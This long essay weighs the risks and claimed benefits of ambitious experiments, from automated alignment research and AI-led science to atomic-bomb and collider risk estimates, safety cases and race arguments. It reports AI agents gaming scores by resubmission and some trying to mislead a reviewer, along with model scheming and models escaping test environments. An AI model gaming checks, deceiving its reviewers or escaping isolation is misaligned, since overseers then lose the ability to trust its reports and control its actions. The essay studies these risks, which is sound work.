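In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether language models could help to align themselves. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in other models, including deception, excessive agreement with users and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

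For each fault, the researchers chose a small model and three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. Their score was how much of the gap to perfect behaviour they closed, so raising a model from 60% to 90% on a test would close three-quarters of the gap. The combined score fell to zero if any one benchmark failed to improve.

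The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. A separate copy of Claude checked the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.

The agents reduced all ten faults, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

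Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the most hopeful proposals are likely to be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues point this out and say the comparison isn't direct.

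In Anthropic's summary, the agents' lead looks larger in the chart for deception than in the text. The chart shows that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the average human proposal closed 20%. In the text, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one.

A further experiment came closer to the 2023 plan, in which AI would align its more capable successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the score came from Petri, the tool Sonnet 5 also used to choose between methods. Anthropic's full training also has to address more than ten faults.

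The researchers found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by luck, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these became a reported result, but the researchers could count only the cheating they detected. They warn that an agent that tries harder to get a high score might hide its cheating better.

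The main limitation is that all ten faults already had tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research involves vague tasks that people find hard to check. Even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing conclusions containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then believe that a dangerous model was aligned. This is worse than an experiment that fails openly, because the developer may go on to use the model.

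Developers have already relied on safety tests that missed a serious problem. After investigating cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

The August study therefore gives good reason to expect that AI can help fix known, measurable faults. It is much weaker evidence that AI can help fix faults nobody knows how to measure, which matter most if developers are relying on automated research to make far more capable AI safe.

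### An enzyme system and 722 mathematics papers

Two announcements in 2026 offered more direct evidence that AI can speed up science. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent found repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

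Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might have uses in gene therapy. He also predicted "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases. Further experiments can test whether the finding is useful in gene therapy, but the prediction is harder to test because it doesn't specify a date, a disease or a measure of progress.

Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Anthropic had released the results without peer review. Even among the 101 discoveries in the 2003 study, which had appeared in leading journals, only five led to licensed treatments.

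The credit is also disputed. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his group had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings. He had shared key results with Claude while using it for work, and feared that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations and said it knew of no earlier publication about the system. In early October, NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

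If Mestre's account is right, people had already made the discovery, even if Claude then made it independently. The benefit of using Claude would be a faster search and earlier publication. That could still be valuable, since the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, but it wouldn't shorten the laboratory work and human trials that follow.

OpenAI's mathematical results are easier to check. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about 9% of them. OpenAI deserves credit for revealing how many problems it tried, because readers could not have inferred the number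 of failures from the manuscripts alone.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that one of the three had a sign error that also affected the other two, and that OpenAI corrected 14 more papers. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, so the small number of withdrawals doesn't mean that the rest are sound.

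OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. This strongly protects against mistakes like the sign error, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it would be much better evidence of mathematical ability than hundreds of unchecked papers. But success in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, doesn't show how likely we are to cure a disease or align a superintelligence.

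### Making success claims testable

A better estimate starts with a base rate, the share of similar projects that succeeded. Someone proposing an early medical discovery could begin with the 5% of such discoveries that led to a licensed treatment, then explain why this project deserves a higher or lower figure. AI has no comparable long record, but developers can build one by publishing every attempt, including failures. For example, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in the laboratory, a success rate of 11% for an early step towards a possible drug.

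Proposers should also make predictions with dates and probabilities, so that others can score them. One method counts success as 1 and failure as 0, then averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. If a developer gives ten projects a 50% chance each and one succeeds, its score is 0.25. Forecasts of 10% would have scored 0.09. Someone other than the developer should decide which projects succeeded.

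Fixing the plan before seeing the results also helps. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method in a short paper before they saw its score, so the agents couldn't invent a better explanation afterwards. Human researchers can also write down why they expect a benefit before they see the results.

Finally, people who propose a risky experiment should say in advance what would make them give up. In medicine, it would be sensible to reconsider after 10 or 12 years without a human study. For automated alignment research, outside experts could plant subtle errors in safety studies and see whether the AI finds them. If the AI still missed too many errors by an agreed date, the developer would have to stop citing automated alignment as a reason to build more capable models, and justify the risk by other benefits.

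## How the chance of disaster is calculated

Researchers can estimate the chance of success partly by counting how often similar projects succeeded. They can't estimate the chance of a world-ending disaster this way, because one has never happened. Physicists have instead tried to work it out from what they know about nature, beginning with the atomic bomb.

### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction and the heat set off more reactions in the surrounding air, it might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the discussion in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity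 and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report numbered LA-602. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain more energy than it loses. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The three men compared the gains with the losses over a wide range of temperatures. Where they didn't know a value, they chose one that made the reaction more likely to spread. In one version, they assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction.

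The air always lost more energy than it gained, although the gap narrowed as the air got hotter. To reach the temperatures where the gap was narrowest, a bomb would have to be far bigger than any then planned and heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air. Even then, radiation would pick up extra energy from electrons as it left such a large volume, which would cool the air further.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the three physicists still mentioned a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way. They gave no figure for the chance of disaster, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

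The famous figure of about three in a million comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, 14 years after the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that. She wrote that calculation showed it was slightly lower, so the work went on. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such risk.

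Bethe rejected the number. In 1976 he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. But when Kent asked him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck, but can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it.

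Bethe was right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air, but a physicist's claim that something is impossible depends on the physics being correct and the calculation leaving nothing out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a later Los Alamos calculation that did leave something out. In 1954 the laboratory's designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

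### The collider and the 120 deaths

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* explains the fear that a collision might create a strangelet, a tiny particle of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. In the worst case, the strangelet would absorb all the normal matter it touched and, after many years, consume the planet.

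Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which suggests that similar collisions at RHIC are safe. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving at close to the speed of light and would probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be moving slowly enough to survive.

To close the gap, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on too. Any slow strangelets they made would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed new stars, which the strangelets would then consume in explosions resembling supernovas. Astronomers see only a few supernovas per galaxy every thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues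 calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be less than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC planned about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year for ten years, so the risk over its lifetime was less than

10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 50 million.

Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. According to Kent, De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the number of people on Earth.

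The multiplication is a standard expected-value calculation, but the 120 is an upper bound. If doctors give a new drug to 1,000 people and none of them dies, they can be fairly sure that it kills fewer than about three in 1,000. The true rate could still be zero. Testing it on more people would lower the bound without making the drug safer. The 2 × 10⁻⁸ likewise depends on how much evidence the stars provide. Kent himself says that the real risk is zero if current physical theory is right.

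He objected that physicists had called the bound reassuring on its own. To test that claim, he asked whether we would still go ahead if the real risk were as high as the bound allows. He also showed that Dar and colleagues were plainly wrong to write that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of disasters over that time could be as high as one.

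The main case for RHIC's safety rested on theory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's safety review, list four conditions for a disaster:

1. Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
2. Lumps small enough for a collider to make can last long enough to do harm.
3. Collisions like RHIC's can produce them.
4. The lumps have a negative electric charge, since a positive one would repel other nuclei.

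Experts considered each condition unlikely. Theory also suggested that RHIC was less likely to make strangelets than earlier, less powerful machines that had done no harm. Jaffe and colleagues therefore wrote that they did not consider the evidence from the Moon and stars "central to the argument for safety".

That was the revised version of their review. According to Kent, the first version said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists removed the phrase after he criticised it, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider its approval.

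Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already listed several ways the bounds could fail while the theoretical arguments still held. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but fall apart in space before reaching a star. This gives some support to the decision to rely on theory, but it also means the bounds were a weaker backup than they looked.

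Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help set the acceptable risk well before it starts. As a guide, he used a British rule for nuclear waste, which allows at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of an event that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this up to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, two million times stricter than the bound from supernovas. If future generations count too, his limit falls to 10⁻²².

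One objection is that these limits ignore benefits. Kent partly agrees, since RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily be more than 10⁻¹⁵. But anyone who uses this defence has to argue that the benefit is worth the risk, and can no longer call the risk negligible.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety report finds that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, so the true figure also has to account for the chance that the argument is flawed.

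Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways: with a sound argument or with a flawed one. The probability of each is the chance of that kind of argument multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that kind of argument. Adding them together gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

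In Ord and colleagues' example, P(X|A) is the reported one in a billion. They suppose that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the report's calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make hardly any difference.

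The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if there is a flaw, which is the hardest number to estimate. The table uses a fixed one in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| Zero | about 1 in a billion |

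A scientific argument probably has more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet argument from supernovas has about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

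The astronomical case for RHIC had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, everyone still alive would be on a planet that had escaped them. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at less than 10⁻¹² a year, so the original conclusion still held.

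To find where an argument might fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- **Theory** is the background science. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
- **The model** applies the theory to a particular case. The Castle Bravo designers understood nuclear physics, but their model left out an important reaction.
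- **Calculation** covers arithmetic and software. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all good enough. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. Most of the remaining 1.2% or so comes from the model, so a reviewer should spend most of their time checking the model.

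Ord and colleagues argue that this method does not make every remote fear serious. Nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But they argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

This works for pencils but not for colliders, because someone has described how a collider could cause the disaster. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed, would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

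They were probably too pessimistic here. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the feared disaster likely, because the disaster still has to be physically possible. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, all four of the conditions in Brookhaven's review would have to hold, and a mistake about one of them wouldn't make the others true. That is a reason to put P(X|not A) well below 0.15%, at least for strangelets. The formula is still useful because it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about.

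Separate arguments can also protect against a flaw in any one of them. Physicists at CERN gave three arguments that tiny black holes would not be dangerous. The first was that they would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside stars or planets. The third was that dense stars would not have survived if black holes could grow quickly. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the arguments share some physics, so one mistake could undermine more than one of them.

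### Why AI has no comparable bound

Collisions like those in particle colliders have happened countless times in nature without causing disaster, but there is no such natural record for training large AI models. There is also no known law of physics that would prevent a model from causing a catastrophe, in the way that energy loss prevents a nuclear explosion from igniting the atmosphere. Virologists estimating the chance of a pandemic can at least count past laboratory accidents. AI developers have a short record of small incidents, all involving models less capable than the ones they plan to build.

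Analysts don't have a complete list of what could go wrong with AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to count it, so they mainly need to find out how often it happens. With AI, some of the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has imagined, and an analyst can't give a probability to an event that isn't on the list.

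Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team should write detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters should estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The proposal would lengthen the list of scenarios and force people to be specific. It might also calm some fears, if a frightening scenario required many unlikely steps. But the probabilities would still be judgements, with few past events to check them against.

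This makes it hard to use a risk threshold, which is the highest chance of a stated harm that an organisation will accept. Compton's three in a million and Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year are both risk thresholds. AI developers rely more on capability thresholds because they can test whether a model can do something dangerous. To work out the risk from what a model can do, they would need several more numbers. Suppose a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. If thieves had a 1% chance of stealing it each year, and a 1% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the annual risk from theft would be one in 10,000. A developer could compare this with a threshold, but both 1% figures would be guesses.

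Expert estimates of the danger from AI are also hard to apply to a particular experiment. Häggström's double-digit percentage, for example, is for AI as a whole. If the total risk were 10% and came equally from 1,000 large training runs, each run would carry a risk of about one in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. In reality the risk would differ greatly between runs, and an overall estimate doesn't show which are most dangerous.

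Tegmark, one of the two people who found the flaw in the collider argument, nevertheless called on AI companies in 2025 to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which he named the "Compton constant". Publishing this number would be useful if companies also published their assumptions, because outsiders could then see why one company's answer was 1% and another's was 30%. But Compton's own figure is a poor precedent because it apparently wasn't based on a calculation. A company under pressure to publish a percentage could easily publish one without calculating it either.

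### Safety cases

Developers can also set out their reasoning in a safety case. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted them long before OpenAI proposed something similar for AI training.

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. Its writers list the hazards that could make the claim false, then explain how they have controlled each one and what evidence supports this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example with two hazards: a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the example covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. This layout makes it easier to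 see if a step is missing.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases usually focus on whether to release a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of their choices throughout its design as well as the final tests. A developer who considers safety only after training has missed the chance to change what went into the model.

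This criticism is especially relevant to high-risk experiments. A safety case for release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

Feakins and colleagues also found an AI safety case that presented evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. For example, a developer might claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack because it failed a set of hacking tests. The developer would still need to explain why those tests cover what real attackers could do. Without that explanation, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

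Some risk will always remain. British safety law requires the people responsible to reduce it until the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is difficult to apply to human extinction, since almost any sacrifice could seem proportionate. Feakins and colleagues mention a finding by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that a training method could cut a model's rate of scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Feakins and colleagues don't give a number for how much would be. Most AI safety cases don't give one either, because they rely mainly on qualitative arguments.

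Ord and colleagues' formula can help here. Imagine a safety case that puts the chance of a catastrophe during a training run at one in 100,000. AI is a young science, so suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is

(0.00001 × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000, which is 100 times the figure in the safety case. These numbers are invented, but they show where more work would help. If the developer ran more tests and cut its own estimate to one in a billion, the overall risk would barely change. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the risk.

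A second safeguard would also lower the risk. The developer might argue that the model can't carry out a serious attack, and that even if it can, it couldn't escape from its isolated computers. If each argument had a 10% chance of being wrong and the two were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1% of the time, and the overall risk would fall to about one in 9,000. But a model that is better at hacking than its tests suggested is also more likely to escape. If the second argument were wrong half the time when the first was wrong, the risk would be about one in 2,000.

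An AI developer's risk estimate can have the same three kinds of flaw. The developer's theory might be wrong, for example if it holds that models that behave well in tests will behave well elsewhere. Its model of the experiment might leave out a faulty network setting, like the one that let an OpenAI system reach the internet in September 2026. The developer might also add up the test scores incorrectly. An outside reviewer could estimate the chance of each flaw, and a separate team could try to prove that the system is dangerous, as Ord and colleagues recommend for any risk with very high stakes.

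They also suggest using the same argument to predict smaller accidents, which happen often enough to count. A developer could apply this to minor escapes, in which a model gets out of its test environment without doing serious damage. Suppose the developer's safety case implies one such escape in every 1,000 training runs, but three happen in the first 100. If the prediction were right, the chance of seeing at least that many would be less than one in 6,000. The developer should then assume that the argument is flawed and stop relying on what it implies about catastrophes.

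## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

When the evidence for an experiment's safety is weak, its supporters often point to a competitor. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. A rival will run the experiment, whatever we do.
2. The rival will be less careful than we are, or will use the results for worse ends.
3. If we abstain, the public will therefore be no safer.
4. We would also lose our influence over the field, so we should go first.

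Even if the claims about the rival are true, abstaining may make the public safer. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if a careful team runs it and a 2% chance if a careless rival does, and the rival has a 60% chance of running it. If the careful team abstains, the total risk is 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%. If the careful team goes first and the rival gives up, the risk falls to 1% and the argument works. But if the rival is as likely to go ahead as before, the total risk is about 2.2%.

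Supporters therefore have to show that going first would stop the rival, make the rival more careful, or protect people from what the rival does. Going first can't stop a rival who will run the experiment whatever anyone else does.

Going first may even speed the rival up. A first success shows that the thing is possible, attracts investors and gives competitors something to copy. If this raised the rival's chance of going ahead from 60% to 90%, the total risk would be about 2.8%. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. His request implies that the leading companies' work sometimes helps their rivals.

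Copying also makes it harder to tell how close a race is. Saunders points out that a competitor who has kept up by copying may not be able to overtake. He warns developers not to "race your own shadow", meaning not to hurry because of a rival whose progress they haven't checked. He thinks anyone who cites China as a reason to go faster should track the data centres China is building.

It is also hard to show that a rival would be worse. Saunders thinks some Western AI companies are more responsible than others, but is unsure by how much. He is afraid of an authoritarian state having dangerous technology, but more afraid of both sides escalating and cutting corners on safety.

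Some evidence supports the claim about influence. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in believing this, but it is a plausible way for one company to improve others. thezvi likes the idea, but replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too.

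### The race with Germany

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a response to a feared rival. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormous explosion possible. The Independent quotes him as later recalling, "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice". It hadn't occurred to him that he might do so himself. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces the reasoning that changed his mind. Rotblat persuaded himself that Britain and its allies needed a bomb too, though he never intended anyone to use it, because only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one.

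In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme, and the warning supported his own case for speeding up the American one. His fear was still reasonable, since the two countries had made similar progress. But around the time the Americans decided to build a bomb, the Germans decided it would take too much effort and stopped treating it as a priority.

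By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while there were definite reasons to doubt it. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country *had been* in a serious race with Germany.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The remark shocked him, but he stayed. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Late that year, Allied investigators entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. Rotblat then resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A New York Review of Books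 article, whose writer had corresponded with Rotblat, calls him the only scientist the writer knew of who left for this reason.

Rotblat asked why others who had joined because of Germany stayed on. The most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and put off discussing the bomb's use until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that even together, these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

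This is one man's account, written 40 years later. It relies on conversations from before he announced his departure or from long afterwards, because security officers wouldn't let him discuss it at the time. They had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying, and according to The New York Review of Books, they threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to give a family reason instead, so colleagues who might have found his argument persuasive had less chance to hear it.

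The project outlived its original justification partly because the people working on it had found new ones. Saving lives in the war with Japan was a serious but different reason, and it required a fresh decision about using the bomb against a country that didn't have one. The fear of Germany was also very hard to dispel, because Groves treated any remaining doubt as a reason to continue.

The wartime project supports Saunders's advice to write down the conditions for leaving a race, and a plan for leaving, before joining it. But a single case can't show what an AI company would do. One such condition would be a lead large enough that going faster is unnecessary. A company that met this condition could stop making its models more capable and work on products and reliability instead. Saunders doesn't expect it to close.

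### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous experiment can go ahead even if every team that could run it is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this can happen when any member of a group can act alone and each relies on their own judgement. Its examples include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but one person who thought it harmless was enough to start a plague of rabbits.

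Imagine that five groups are considering an experiment that is in fact too dangerous. Each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The experiment stays undone only if all five judge correctly, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. For N groups that each have a chance p of making the mistake, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues call this effect the unilateralist's curse. It resembles what happens at an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

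The unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that someone else will run the experiment anyway, but it also gives a team a reason not to go ahead. A team that wants to proceed after four others have refused should suspect that it has made the largest mistake in judging the experiment's value.

Real groups don't make entirely independent mistakes, because they may use the same flawed test or feel the same commercial pressure. In the table, each group still has a 20% chance of being wrong. The middle row assumes that all five rely on one shared judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

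| How the groups' errors are related | At least one group wrongly proceeds | A majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 6% |
| Shared half the time | 44% | 13% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that somebody goes ahead, because there are fewer separate chances to make a mistake. But they make a vote less useful, since five groups that share an error will all vote the same way. Commercial pressure could push each group's chance of error above 20%, which would make every figure in the table worse.

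Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest several ways to do this.

The groups could share their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but sometimes the information is itself dangerous, and people can still disagree after seeing the same facts.

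Each group could also ask what the experiment would be worth if every other group had rejected it. In one version of the paper's model, the true values of possible projects and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one group could act, it should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two groups could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real experiment, but each group should still demand stronger evidence as the number of groups that could act grows.

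The simplest remedy is to let the group decide. Its members can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or refrain from acting if they think they would lose a vote. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, American microbiologists halted research that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974. They resumed it after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

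A vote among only the groups able to run the experiment would leave out people who had thought it too dangerous to prepare for, as well as everyone else who might be harmed. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't settle who should vote.

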